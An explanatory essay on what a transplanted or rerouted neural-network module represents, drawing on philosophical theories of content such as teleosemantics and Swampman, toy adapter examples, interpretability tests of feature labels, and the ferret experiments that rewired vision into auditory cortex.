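# What determines the meaning of a rerouted or transplanted module in neural networks

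## What it means to move a module, and where its meaning might come from

An artificial neural network is a long calculation whose settings come from training on examples. Once a network works, engineers often reuse part of it. They give the part kinds of input it wasn't trained on, or connect it to a piece of a different network, sometimes with only a small trained map in between. The part still produces numbers, but people disagree about what those numbers now stand for. Philosophers of mind were debating versions of this question, using frogs and imaginary creatures as examples, well before anyone joined two image classifiers. Some people think the meaning of the numbers depends on what now causes them, some think it depends on what the rest of the network does with them, and some think it depends on both.

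### Layers, activations and adapters

A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and outputs a new list. A network with three layers computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and the result a score for each of ten digits. The numbers a layer outputs for a particular input are its activations, and each place in the list is one neuron. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs are correct on the examples. An engineer can then freeze the weights, holding them fixed while something else trains.

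A module is any part of a network that someone treats as a unit, such as a neuron, a layer or the whole first half. When parts of two networks are joined, the sender supplies activations and the receiver takes them as input. The two rarely fit together directly. Their lists of activations may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the tenth neuron in one has no particular relation to the tenth neuron in the other. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that researchers usually treat the order of neurons within a layer as arbitrary, and that most measures of similarity between layers ignore reordering. The connection therefore needs an adapter, a small trained map (often a single matrix) that converts the sender's activations into a form the receiver can use.

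### What can change when a module moves

A module in a network receives input from upstream components and sends output to downstream ones. Moving the module can replace the upstream components, the downstream ones, or both.

A module can receive new inputs while the parts that read its output stay the same. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches to the left for an object on the right. The glasses change only which internal state goes with which scene. The visual system carries as much information about the scene as before, and the rest of the brain at first uses that information in the old way.

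A module can still work when its inputs change, though. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a child who judges whether two shapes match, whether two faces show the same expression, and whether those two judgments agree. If arrows that point up or down replace the faces, the same inner comparison can still work, provided the child maps "up" and "down" onto the values previously used for facial expressions. If the child fails with arrows, the inner state represented at best sameness among faces, not sameness in general.

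Outside machine learning, it is also common for a new system to read a signal whose causes haven't changed. Baker and colleagues mention brain-wave recordings that feed a login system. The brain activity has the same causes as before, but the login system uses its pattern to identify the person, whatever thought it went with.

Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Martin Davies in which a moved module has both new inputs and new outputs. A component of one creature's visual system, the "visex", computes the surface structure of objects from small differences between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component in another creature's auditory system, the "audex", computes properties of sounds. If the two were swapped, neither creature would behave differently. Egan concludes that they are the same computational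 mechanism despite their different surroundings. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, thinks it is an open question whether the states of a visual system and an auditory system are of the same kind, even when both compute the same function.

Joining a sender to a receiver through an adapter is hard to classify because the classification depends on which half is called the module. The sender keeps its old inputs but new components use its outputs, whereas the receiver gets new inputs and the same components as before use its outputs. People sometimes disagree about what a joined network represents only because they are treating different halves as the module.

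### Information, effect, label

The "meaning" of an activation can refer to its information, its effect or its label. An activation carries information about something in the world when it depends statistically on that thing. Its effect is whatever would change downstream if the activation were different. Its label, if it has one, is a person's description of it, such as "dog ears", "French text" or "seven".

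Knowing what information a part of a network contains often doesn't tell us what effect that information has. As Baker and colleagues note, the output of the retina contains the information needed to tell a cat from a dog, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Information can also be easy to extract and still go unused. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared two ways of looking for a particular relation inside a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One used a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the relation from the activations. The other replaced the activations at a location with those from a different input and observed the output. The replacements identified only a small number of locations where the relation had a causal effect, and they distinguished between locations far better than the probes did.

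Philosophical views differ on how to label a module. On the source view, a module represents whatever causes its activity, or whatever its activity carries information about. On the use view, it represents whatever the parts that read it use it to stand for. Martínez's encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation* (2025) describes the contrast in terms of a producer that makes a signal and a consumer that uses it. Some theorists, including Fred Dretske, derive the signal's content from its ties to the producer, while Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that the consumer determines the content.

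The joint view requires both information from the source and a matching use downstream. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* sets out one version with three conditions: the state carries information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. On the observer-relative view, a label is a description chosen for a purpose, and there is no further fact about which label is right. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, calls such a description a "gloss" and holds that the same kind of state might have had a different content, or none. The choice of label is still constrained. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan allows that a state could represent stock prices only if it tracked the market, which requires a causal connection to market prices.

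### A red patch and a digit reader

A toy example, small enough to check by hand, shows the differences. The receiver takes in two numbers, z = (z1, z2), and outputs "seven" if z1 is larger than z2, otherwise "one". It learned this rule in its original network, where the layers before it gave (1, 0) for a handwritten seven and (0, 1) for a handwritten one. The sender comes from elsewhere and gives (1, 0) for a red patch and (0, 1) for a green one. Both parts are frozen.

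An identity adapter placed between them passes every vector through unchanged, so a red patch reaches the receiver as (1, 0) and yields "seven", while a green patch yields "one". A swapping adapter instead turns (a, b) into (b, a), so a red patch reaches the receiver as (0, 1) and yields "one", while a green patch yields "seven".

What does z = (1, 0) represent when it arrives at the receiver?

| View | Original network | Identity adapter | Swapping adapter |
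|---|---|---|---|
| Source | a handwritten seven | a red patch | a green patch |
| Use | a seven | a seven | a seven |
| Joint | a seven | nothing settled, or a red patch misrepresented as a seven | nothing settled, or a green patch misrepresented as a seven |
| Observer-relative | "seven", for most purposes | "red" or "seven", depending on the purpose | "green" or "seven", depending on the purpose |

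At the sender's exit, (1, 0) goes with red under either adapter, because the swap happens afterwards. Someone who says "this vector means red" therefore has to say which side of the adapter they are reading it on.

In the original network, a handwritten seven causes the vector and the receiver uses the vector to report sevens, so all four views imply the same meaning for it. The transplant makes their implications differ.

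The entries for the joint view need explaining because, with the identity adapter, the vector carries information about redness but the receiver uses it to announce a digit. If the receiver's training history still determines what the vector is for, the joined network is making a mistake, because a red patch has triggered its state for sevens. If history does not count, the state has information and a use but no content that unites them. Now suppose an engineer adopts the joined network for sorting paint samples, with "seven" as the agreed code for red. Information and use then match again, and on the joint view the vector plausibly represents red. Nothing inside the network has changed, so a defender of the joint view has to say what determines the network's task.

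The paint-sorting engineer is a problem for the use view as well. In the table, the user is the receiver. But Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation minimally, as the process or entity that the representation feeds into and that performs the task in question. A later subsystem, the whole machine or a person outside it can all meet that definition. If the engineer is the user, the use view gives "red" for the identity adapter. The question "What do the readers do with it?" can't be answered until we specify how far downstream the readers extend.

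The adapter determines which colour maps to which answer, and nothing in either frozen part favours sending red to "seven". The identity adapter seems natural only because the two lists happen to be numbered in the same way. That numbering is arbitrary, and if the sender's two neurons are renumbered, the swapping adapter becomes the one that gives "seven" for red. Training does not remove the choice. An engineer who trains the adapter on correct answers must first decide which answer is correct for a red patch. An engineer who trains it only to produce the kind of vectors the receiver normally gets will find both adapters perfect, since each produces only (1, 0) and (0, 1). Choosing between them requires a pairing of colours with digits that comes from outside both parts.

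An adapter can lose information that no later step can recover. For example, if an adapter replaces both coordinates with their average, red and green both become (0.5, 0.5). Since z1 is then not larger than z2, every patch yields "one". *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states that, in networks joined in this way, a deterministic adapter cannot generate information that its input lacks. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. So when a joined network does tell red from green, the sender must have supplied the difference, although this does not determine which name the network gives to each colour.

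A bigger adapter would make the result even harder to interpret, since it could do much of the computing itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a related 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues. If an analyst may use any map at all between an algorithm and a network's internal states, then, under mild conditions, every network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm for it. The map in that theorem is the analyst's and not part of the network, but a powerful adapter raises the same suspicion that it may create the match it seems to reveal.

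### Two ways to test a label

Researchers test a module's label in two ways. In an input test, they check whether the label predicts what activates the module. In an intervention test, they alter the module's activity and check whether the label predicts what changes in the output.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) applies both an input test and an intervention test to descriptions of features, which are directions or units in a network's activations that researchers treat as carrying one concept. For the input test, a language model reads a feature's description and writes some examples that should activate the feature and some that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first set. For the intervention test, the researchers clamp the feature to a high value and have the network generate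 text, then repeat this with a different feature. They check whether the description fits the text from the feature it describes rather than the text from the other one.

We can run both tests on z1 in the joined network with the identity adapter, assuming that the sender gives (0, 0) for anything neither red nor green. The label "red patch" passes the input test. The label "seven" fails it because a black seven on white paper gives (0, 0), and the network outputs "one". However, "seven" passes the intervention test, since clamping z1 to 5 makes the network output "seven" whatever the picture shows. "Red patch" fails that test because a tester can't use it to predict the digit unless they already know how the adapter pairs colours with answers. In the original network, "seven" would have passed both tests.

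Scoring labels by input tests alone assumes the source view, and scoring them by intervention tests alone assumes the use view. A supporter of the joint view wants both kinds of result, and they must concern the same property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes this kind of case for Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. The model's internal states carry information about the board, and altering those states changes the moves it predicts.

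People who inspect or edit models rely on labels because nobody can read millions of activations directly, but a label that passes one test can mislead someone who needed the other. An inspector who trusts the label "seven" on z1 would report handwritten digits in a stream of pictures that contains only coloured squares. An editor who trusts "red patch" might hold z1 at zero so that the network stops reacting to red but still picks out green. Red patches would then reach the receiver as (0, 0) and green ones as (0, 1), and the network would output "one" for both. Labels can also mislead when nothing has been transplanted. *From Input to Output* (2026), which labels features in ordinary language models, reports that in the middle layers the texts that activate a feature are not a reliable guide to its effect on the output.

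## The frog and the fly: theories of what an internal state represents

A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving objects. Where frogs live, these are usually flies, and flies are food. Cells in the frog's visual system become active when such an object passes, and their activity triggers the snap. Philosophers who want a theory of what internal states represent have long argued over whether this activity means "small, dark, moving thing", "fly" or "food".

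The frog's ordinary behaviour fits all three, but they differ over what counts as a mistake. If the frog snaps at a black bead that someone flicks past it, its state is false if it means "food" but true if it means "small, dark, moving thing", in which case the frog was just unlucky. Many philosophers think that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it, so a theory of content has to allow for error.

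### Why causes alone are not enough

The simplest source view is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example of a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor found with this view. Joan sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. If her belief represents whatever causes beliefs of that type, its content is "a cat or a small fox", so she hasn't made a mistake. The same reasoning would make every other error a correct belief. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because each new cause adds another "or" to the content.

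An internal state's causes also form a chain. A fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the frog's retina, and the image excites cells further in, so the frog's state depends on the light and the image as much as on the fly. A theory based on statistical information instead of causes has the same problem. Baker and colleagues discuss cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell's activity carries information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects, and surface texture. If carrying information were enough for representing, the cell would represent all three.

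Teleosemantic theories derive an internal state's content from functions, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. On the usual historical account, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured parts of its type. A damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so functions provide a standard that a part can fail to meet. Teleosemantic theorists disagree about whether a state's content depends on the function of the system that produces it or of the systems that use it.

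### Dretske and Neander: what the state is supposed to respond to

Dretske started from a relation he called indication. A state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and is certain given the state and suitable background circumstances. Indication therefore can't be wrong. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since a thing can fail to perform its function.

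Dretske noticed a gap in this proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, which in their waters leads down to the oxygen-poor mud they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward, where they die. That looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-poor mud. But their function could just as plausibly be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly. In 1986 Dretske responded by requiring learning. A creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing has no fixed list of nearer signals that its state could represent instead. Critics doubt that this solves the problem, and the requirement seems to deny content to the senses an animal is born with.

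Karen Neander developed a source theory without the learning requirement. In it, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. She adds a condition to settle which item in a causal chain the state represents. Selection favoured frogs that responded to certain patterns of light because this was a means of responding to certain objects, not the other way round, so the frog's state represents the object rather than the light.

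For Neander, the frog's state means roughly "something small, dark and moving". Her best argument is that selection can favour a sensitivity only if some ancestors had it, and no frog's visual system responds to whether an object is nutritious or whether it is a fly. She also thinks this content suits the science of vision, which explains how animals detect surface features before any deeper properties.

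A frog that snaps at a bead makes no error on Neander's theory. She accepts this because her theory still allows other kinds of error. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its internal state then misrepresents something large as small.

### Millikan: what the rest of the frog needs

Millikan looks at how a state is used after it occurs. In her theory, a representation stands between a producer and one or more consumers, which selection or learning has shaped to work together. The frog's visual system is the producer, and the mechanisms that aim and fire the tongue are the consumer. The consumer's function is to get food into the frog. The signal's content is whatever it had to correspond to on past occasions for the snap to catch food. Snapping fed frogs only when food was there, so the signal means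 "food here now".

The reasoning is easier to see when producer and consumer are separate animals. *Teleosemantics*, which follows Millikan's analysis, uses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys as an example. The monkeys run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and look down when they hear a snake alarm. On this analysis, each call is true when the hearers' response to it would help them survive.

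On Millikan's approach, the frog's state represents food rather than other links in the causal chain, because neither reflected light nor an image on the retina feeds a frog. The approach also tolerates unreliable signals, since the state needs to have coincided with food only often enough for past frogs to benefit. And it allows a state to represent something that can't cause it, such as nutritiousness, which is invisible. Millikan asks how a tortoise could ever think of something as food if only causes counted.

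Critics say Millikan's method puts too much into the content. The frog could die from eating an infected fly or from snapping while a crow stands nearby, so her method may imply that the state means "uninfected food with no crow around". She replies that the frog's eyes receive no such information, so the visual system can't have the function of signalling it. That may be right, but it relies on facts about the producer to settle the content, which a theory based purely on consumers couldn't do.

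Pietroski makes a related objection with a thought experiment. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory the state therefore means that the place is free of snorf, even though the kimu would walk up to a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf. On Neander's theory the state means "red". Millikan accepts the odd result and separates the property a state represents from the property that causes it. "Red" is clearly the better label for predicting when the state will occur, but "free of snorf" explains why kimu have the state.

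### Requiring information as well as use

Nicholas Shea argued in *Consumers Need Information* (2007) that a theory based on use also needs an input condition. We often explain an animal's success by saying that its representation was true. If "true" means only that the circumstances were of the kind in which the behaviour succeeds, we are saying that the frog's snap succeeded because it happened in circumstances where snaps succeed, which is hardly an explanation. Shea therefore requires a simple representation to carry correlational information about its content. The frog's state can meet this condition for "food", since food is more likely to be present when the state occurs than when it doesn't.

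Millikan answered that information does feed simple representational systems, but that it is more local than Shea's correlations, and that we can explain success by truth without mentioning it. She later argued that representations produced in the normal way always carry information about their contents. Her disagreement with Shea is therefore smaller than the terms "use view" and "joint view" suggest. They are most likely to disagree about a state that has a use but carries no information. An engineer can easily create such a state by feeding noise into a trained network.

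### When two properties always occur together

Functions are themselves indeterminate. Fodor imagined a frog in surroundings where every fly is small, dark and moving, and everything small, dark and moving is a fly. A detector of one is then equally a detector of the other, and evolution could not have favoured detecting one over detecting the other. The difficulty remains even when the properties do not always occur together, because selection acts on whole chains of effects. In Neander's example, an altered haemoglobin in antelopes increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where the summer pasture was richer. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, so it is hard to single out one as its function.

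Neander and Millikan can each choose a single content for the frog's state, but they choose different ones. Nicholas Agar combines the two into "small, dark, moving frog food". Karl Bergman suggests accepting that some representations are indeterminate, much as vague words are, and argues that this needn't make human beliefs indeterminate.

An image classifier can be in the frog's position. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a network trained to signal when a photograph shows a stop sign. The network actually responds to a complicated property of the photographs, which they call S. In the training photographs, S and stop signs mostly occur together. But with a few strips of coloured tape on the sign, a photograph can show a stop sign and lack S, and the network then fails to signal. Cappelen and Dever point out that this is a mistake only if the network was a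 stop sign detector, and not if it was a detector of S.

Millikan's method favours "stop sign", at least if the consumer is a car that needs to stop. Neander's verdict depends on what S is. If S is a pattern that the sign itself produces in the photograph, the network responds to signs by responding to S, and her condition about causal chains gives "stop sign". If S is the kind of road that tends to appear behind stop signs, the signs aren't causing the response, and the state represents the road. A researcher can test which it is by photographing signs on other roads, but experiments can't settle whether the car's needs should help determine what the state represents.

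### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined a collision of particles in a swamp that produces, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, would talk and joke so convincingly that Davidson's family wouldn't notice the change. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the historical account of functions, his parts have no functions. Standard teleosemantic theories therefore imply that he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions, which many people find very hard to accept. The objection applies to any source or use theory that derives functions from history.

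Neander replied that intricate organisation in nature always results from a design process, such as evolution, so we assume one even when we are told to imagine there was none. She and Millikan also compared representation with water. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water was never possible, and perhaps a Swampman with thoughts isn't either. Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts, because he takes teleosemantics to be a claim about the actual world, which contains no Swampmen. Other philosophers drop the requirement that functions depend on history. Nanay holds that a part has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so a newly formed Swampman could have functions and contents immediately.

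Shea's later theory, from 2018, keeps a role for history but doesn't require evolution. A system must produce some outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in varying conditions. Some process must also have stabilised the production of that outcome, or the system must have been designed to produce it. The stabilising process can be natural selection, individual learning, or the outcome's past contribution to the system's own survival. Finally, the system's internal states must have a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation.

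Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that on this view Swampman has no settled contents when he first appears, but can acquire them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. They think this matters for AI because language models didn't evolve, so a theory that accepted only evolutionary history would struggle to explain how the models represent anything.

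Cappelen and Dever imagine a network in Oslo that has learned to recognise ducks, and ask whether a copy emailed to Austin is also about ducks. They leave the question open, but a copied network is at least not a Swampman, because its weights come from the original's training. The nearest thing to Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match those weights exactly.

### A trained part with new inputs

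To apply these theories to a network, we have to treat training as a source of functions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that we can. They hold that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. Biological mutations are random, while training moves the weights toward lower loss, but they think this difference is irrelevant because evolution and training both define a goal and a normal way of pursuing it.

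A rerouted module is roughly the reverse of Swampman, because its history doesn't fit its present circumstances. If its old training determines what it represents, it misrepresents its new inputs, as when the digit reader in the previous section's toy network outputs "seven" for a red patch.

But the sender may have a history too, a complication missing from the frog example. If someone trained the sender to give (1, 0) for red, Neander's theory, applied to the sender, gives "red". Millikan's method points to "seven" because of the reader's training. But her theory also requires the producer and consumer to have been designed to cooperate, and this sender and reader were not. Read strictly, it gives the vector no content until something fits the two parts together.

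A trait may also lose its old function. Emus have wings because flight helped their ancestors, but their wings no longer have the function of flying. Some philosophers therefore say that only recent selection determines a trait's function. This view is hard to apply to frozen weights, because they don't vary and selection needs variation. Schwartz proposed that a trait that has stopped varying keeps its function while it remains useful. By that rule, the digit reader would lose its old function in a machine that never receives a digit. Brains, unlike frozen weights, can keep changing after their inputs change, as in the ferrets whose eyes experimenters connected to the auditory pathway.

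We can use a small example to work out whether training the adapter could give the module a new function, and how much training that would take. Suppose an engineer wants "one" for red and "seven" for green. The adapter turns (a, b) into ((1 − t)a + tb, ta + (1 − t)b), and training can change only t. At the start, t = 0, so the adapter leaves every vector unchanged and both answers are wrong. Red reaches the reader as (1 − t, t) and green as (t, 1 − t). Let the loss be the wrong coordinate minus the right one, which is 1 − 2t for both colours. Suppose each training step raises t by 0.1.

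The first four steps reduce the loss from 1 to 0.2 without changing either answer. After the fifth, both colours arrive as (0.5, 0.5), and the reader gives "one" for both, which is right for red and wrong for green. After the sixth, red arrives as (0.4, 0.6) and green as (0.6, 0.4), and both answers are right.

If a function comes from reducing the loss, the adapter arguably has one after the first training step. If it comes from stabilising a successful outcome, which is the usual case for Shea, the adapter can't have one before the first success, at the fifth or sixth step. If the engineer's design is enough, which Shea also allows, the joined network may have its new task before training starts, in which case its early answers are already errors about colours. Because these criteria disagree about which event matters, together they don't set a minimum number of steps.

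This training also doesn't alter the digit reader, so the new function belongs most clearly to the adapter or to the joined network as a whole. Someone who thinks the reader's own training fixes what its inputs mean can still say that the adapter has learned to make red look like a one.

### What philosophers have said about neural networks

Cappelen and Dever argue that what a network's outputs are about depends mainly on its training history. In their example, a bank's network was trained on case files that people had marked "high risk" or "low risk", and this training anchors its output to the property of being high risk. They insist that nobody can discover this content by examining the network's internal computations, so they reject the version of the use view in which later layers determine what earlier ones mean.

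How people use a network's output can still affect what the network represents. Depending on how the theory is spelled out, the bank's network might represent being high risk, or it might represent being either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk person who doesn't speculate in bitcoin. Cappelen and Dever prefer whichever interpretation gives the people interpreting the output more knowledge, which depends partly on whether the bank lends to bitcoin speculators. Two banks could therefore run the same network with the same history and be right to interpret it differently.

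Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also stress history. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they ask how a language model's internal states could refer to the world without depending on human interpretation. They argue that some models, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback, have the causal and historical relations to the world that this requires. In their view, training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for such reference, so connecting a camera to a language model doesn't by itself show that the model's states refer to what the camera records.

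Landau and Keren put more weight on the consumers. They dispute the claim that large networks are converging on a shared picture of reality, which is based on measurements of whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. They argue that such similarity can't solve the disjunction problem, because two networks can organise their inputs in the same way without anything determining what either one represents. They recommend studying what the later parts of a network do with a state during a particular task. Their point also applies to adapters. If an adapter's output closely resembles what the receiver used to get, the resemblance doesn't by itself give the output the old content.

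Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways to treat representations: as information, as usable information, and as information a system actually uses. They don't favor any of them, because each supports different research, and they doubt that even their own group could agree on a single definition.

Cappelen and Dever reach a similar position on some altered networks. They describe a program trained to recognise Pacific black ducks. Engineers convert it to recognise eiders by adjusting its weights, using a description of an eider's colouring but no eider photographs. The converted program works well, although it was trained on a different bird. They also imagine a cancer detector that keeps revising its own categories after training until it disagrees with many of the original labels. It might have become better at finding cancer, found a more useful medical category, or drifted into tracking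 something useless in the blood. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no answer yet, and that people will settle them by deciding how to talk about these systems.

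## Ferrets whose eyes were connected to the auditory pathway

Starting in the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. When the ferrets were adults, their auditory cortex responded to light. The researchers could then use the ferrets' behavior to find out whether the animals treated that light as light or as sound.

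### The surgery

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, through the thalamus, a relay deep inside the brain. Some fibres from the retina run to the visual part of the thalamus, which sends signals to primary visual cortex (V1). Other retinal fibres end in the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. Signals from the ears pass through the midbrain to the auditory part of the thalamus and then to primary auditory cortex (A1).

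The method began with hamsters. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* credits Schneider with showing that when the superior colliculus is damaged at birth, retinal fibres grow into parts of the thalamus that normally receive few or none. Frost, working with hamsters, and Sur, working with ferrets, also cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus. Retinal fibres then grew into it in large numbers.

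Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, operated on ferrets one day after birth. They destroyed the superior colliculus, which deprived some retinal fibres of their usual target, and cut off the auditory thalamus from its usual input. Retinal fibres grew into the auditory thalamus and ended there in scattered clusters, as Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues (1997) found in *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus*. The visual signals then reached A1 along the ordinary path from the auditory thalamus, which the surgeons had left intact.

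The retina is the sender here, A1 is the receiver, and the auditory thalamus acts roughly as the adapter. But A1 wasn't a trained module at the time of surgery. It had never processed sound, because the fibres from the thalamus had not yet grown into the cortex. The sender was also a little unusual, since most of the retinal input to rewired A1 comes from one class of cells, the W cells, whereas V1 gets its input from two other classes.

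### What developed in auditory cortex

In a normal ferret, position in A1 corresponds to sound frequency, which the inner ear lays out along a single line. In the rewired ferrets, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found a two-dimensional map of the retina in A1, with neighbouring places in A1 responding to neighbouring places in the scene (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*).

Many cells in V1 are orientation selective, meaning they respond most strongly to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) reports single-cell recordings in which cells in rewired A1 were about as selective for orientation as cells in normal V1, and similarly selective for direction of movement. But each rewired cell responded to a larger region of the scene, gave poorer responses to visual stimuli, and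 took longer to react when the experimenters electrically stimulated its inputs.

To see how these cells are arranged, Sharma and colleagues showed ferrets moving stripes at different angles and imaged the surface of the cortex, which reflects light differently when the cells beneath it are active. In V1, cells that prefer the same angle sit together in patches, and the patches meet at "pinwheels", points around which the preferred angle rotates. The researchers also injected a tracer that travels back along fibres to find which cells elsewhere in the same area connect to a given spot.

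| | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation tuning | sharp | as sharp as in V1 | no visual response in the images |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | none |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Main direction of those connections | side to side | side to side | front to back |

Rewired A1 therefore had cells like those in V1, but they were arranged in a less orderly way. Patches of cells with the same preferred angle were larger than in V1 and repeated less regularly. The imaging compared only four rewired ferrets with three normal ones for V1 and two for A1. The two research papers also disagree about how strongly cells in rewired A1 respond to visual stimuli. Sharma and colleagues found that they fired about as strongly as cells in V1.

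The researchers also recorded from the anterior field, a neighbouring auditory area that gets signals both from A1 and directly from the auditory thalamus. Its cells had become as sharply tuned to orientation as those in V1. So at least one area that receives A1's output had also developed visual responses, though the direct route from the thalamus may have been partly responsible.

### Left for light, right for sound

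In 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested what ferrets did with the rerouted signals, using animals with only one rewired hemisphere. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the design. The experimenters trained the ferrets to go left for a light that reached the normal hemisphere and right for a sound. They then presented a light in the part of the visual field served only by the rewired pathway, and the ferrets went left.

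Because the experimenters left one hemisphere normal, the ferret could learn the rule for light from ordinary vision and the rule for sound from ordinary hearing. The experimenters could then see which rule it applied to a light that arrived through A1. If they had rewired both hemispheres, they would have had to train the response to light through A1 itself. A ferret could then have learned to go left for what it took to be a peculiar kind of sound, and its success would have shown only that it could tell the activity light caused in A1 from the activity caused by ordinary sounds.

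The rewired hemisphere still had a visual thalamus, so the ferrets might have been using what remained of ordinary vision on that side. The neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer describe the controls for this in *Against cortical reorganisation*. Damaging the visual thalamus did not significantly change the ferrets' performance. Destroying the rewired A1 greatly reduced their detection of light but not of sound. Von Melchner and colleagues also found that ferrets could use the rewired pathway to tell finer stripes from coarser ones, though less acutely than with normal vision.

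Because the ferrets had only two options, going left shows only that they treated the light as more like other lights than like a sound. This still counts against the idea that activity in A1 stands for sound simply because it occurs in A1. It doesn't help to choose between the source view, the use view and the joint view. The label is "light" on all three, because light caused the activity and the ferrets used it as they used other signals of light. On a theory that took functions only from evolution, the label might be "sound", and the ferrets' correct choices would then be the product of an error. Defenders of such a theory could reply that evolution gave the cortex the function of adapting to whatever input arrives.

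### Dominance and deference

Rerouting doesn't always have this result. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, the philosophers Hurley and Noë distinguish two outcomes. In cortical dominance, activity in an area keeps producing the same kind of experience as before, even though its input comes from a new source. In cortical deference, the activity produces the kind of experience associated with the new source.

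Their main example of dominance is the phantom limb. After someone loses an arm, signals from the face seem to spread into the neighbouring part of the cortex that used to receive signals from the arm. When touched on the face, many of these people also feel a touch on the missing arm.

As an example of deference, they cite Braille readers who have been blind from early in life, whose visual cortex becomes active during reading. When researchers briefly disrupted visual cortex with a magnetic pulse, the readers made mistakes and reported missing or extra dots. In sighted people, the same kind of pulse disturbs vision but not touch. Makin and Krakauer are wary of this result because the pulse disrupted reading more when applied to visual cortex than to the touch and movement area for the reading hand. It would be odd for an area that had taken over part of the job to matter more than the area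 that normally does it.

Hurley and Noë also count the ferrets as a case of deference, but they report the philosopher Ned Block's doubt that the animals' experience changed. The rewired cortex might have changed its function and what it represents without changing what the animal experiences. Block's doubt seems right about the ferrets. *Mind Hacks* concludes from their choices that they experienced the light as visual, but a ferret could choose correctly whatever the light was like for it. Hurley and Noë give more weight to the Braille readers because people can describe what they feel. The ferrets' choices are still evidence about what A1's activity represents, whatever the ferrets experienced.

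Hurley and Noë consider two explanations for why an area defers in some cases and dominates in others. The first is that it defers when the new input comes from a different sense and dominates when the input comes from the same one. Synaesthesia seems to be a counterexample. Some people see colours when they hear words, and brain imaging shows activity in a colour area of their visual cortex, which suggests that the area keeps its usual character when speech activates it. The second explanation is that early rerouting leads to deference and late rerouting to dominance. The evidence on people who lost their sight later in life was inconclusive, and Hurley and Noë think that even a perfect correlation with age would not explain the difference.

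Hurley and Noë's own explanation depends on movement. When you turn your head to the left, everything in view shifts to the right. When you walk towards an object, it takes up more of the visual field. Sounds and touches change with movement in different ways. They propose that perceiving something visually consists partly in knowing how to use the patterns typical of vision. In their view, an area defers when rerouting changes the patterns its activity takes part in and the subject masters the new ones.

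They support this with a device that turns a camera's image into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's back. At first the wearer feels only vibrations. After adapting, sometimes for only a few minutes, wearers report perceiving objects at a distance, some partly blocking others. This happens only if the wearer controls the camera. If the camera stays still or someone else moves it, the wearer continues to feel only vibrations.

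The same idea fits the ferrets, since a rewired ferret's eye movements would change activity in A1 the way eye movements change vision. But the ferrets could move freely as they grew up, and the experiments had no equivalent of the stationary camera used with people, so the results don't test this explanation. They fit equally well with the simpler idea that A1 learned from the structure of its visual input, regardless of what the animal did.

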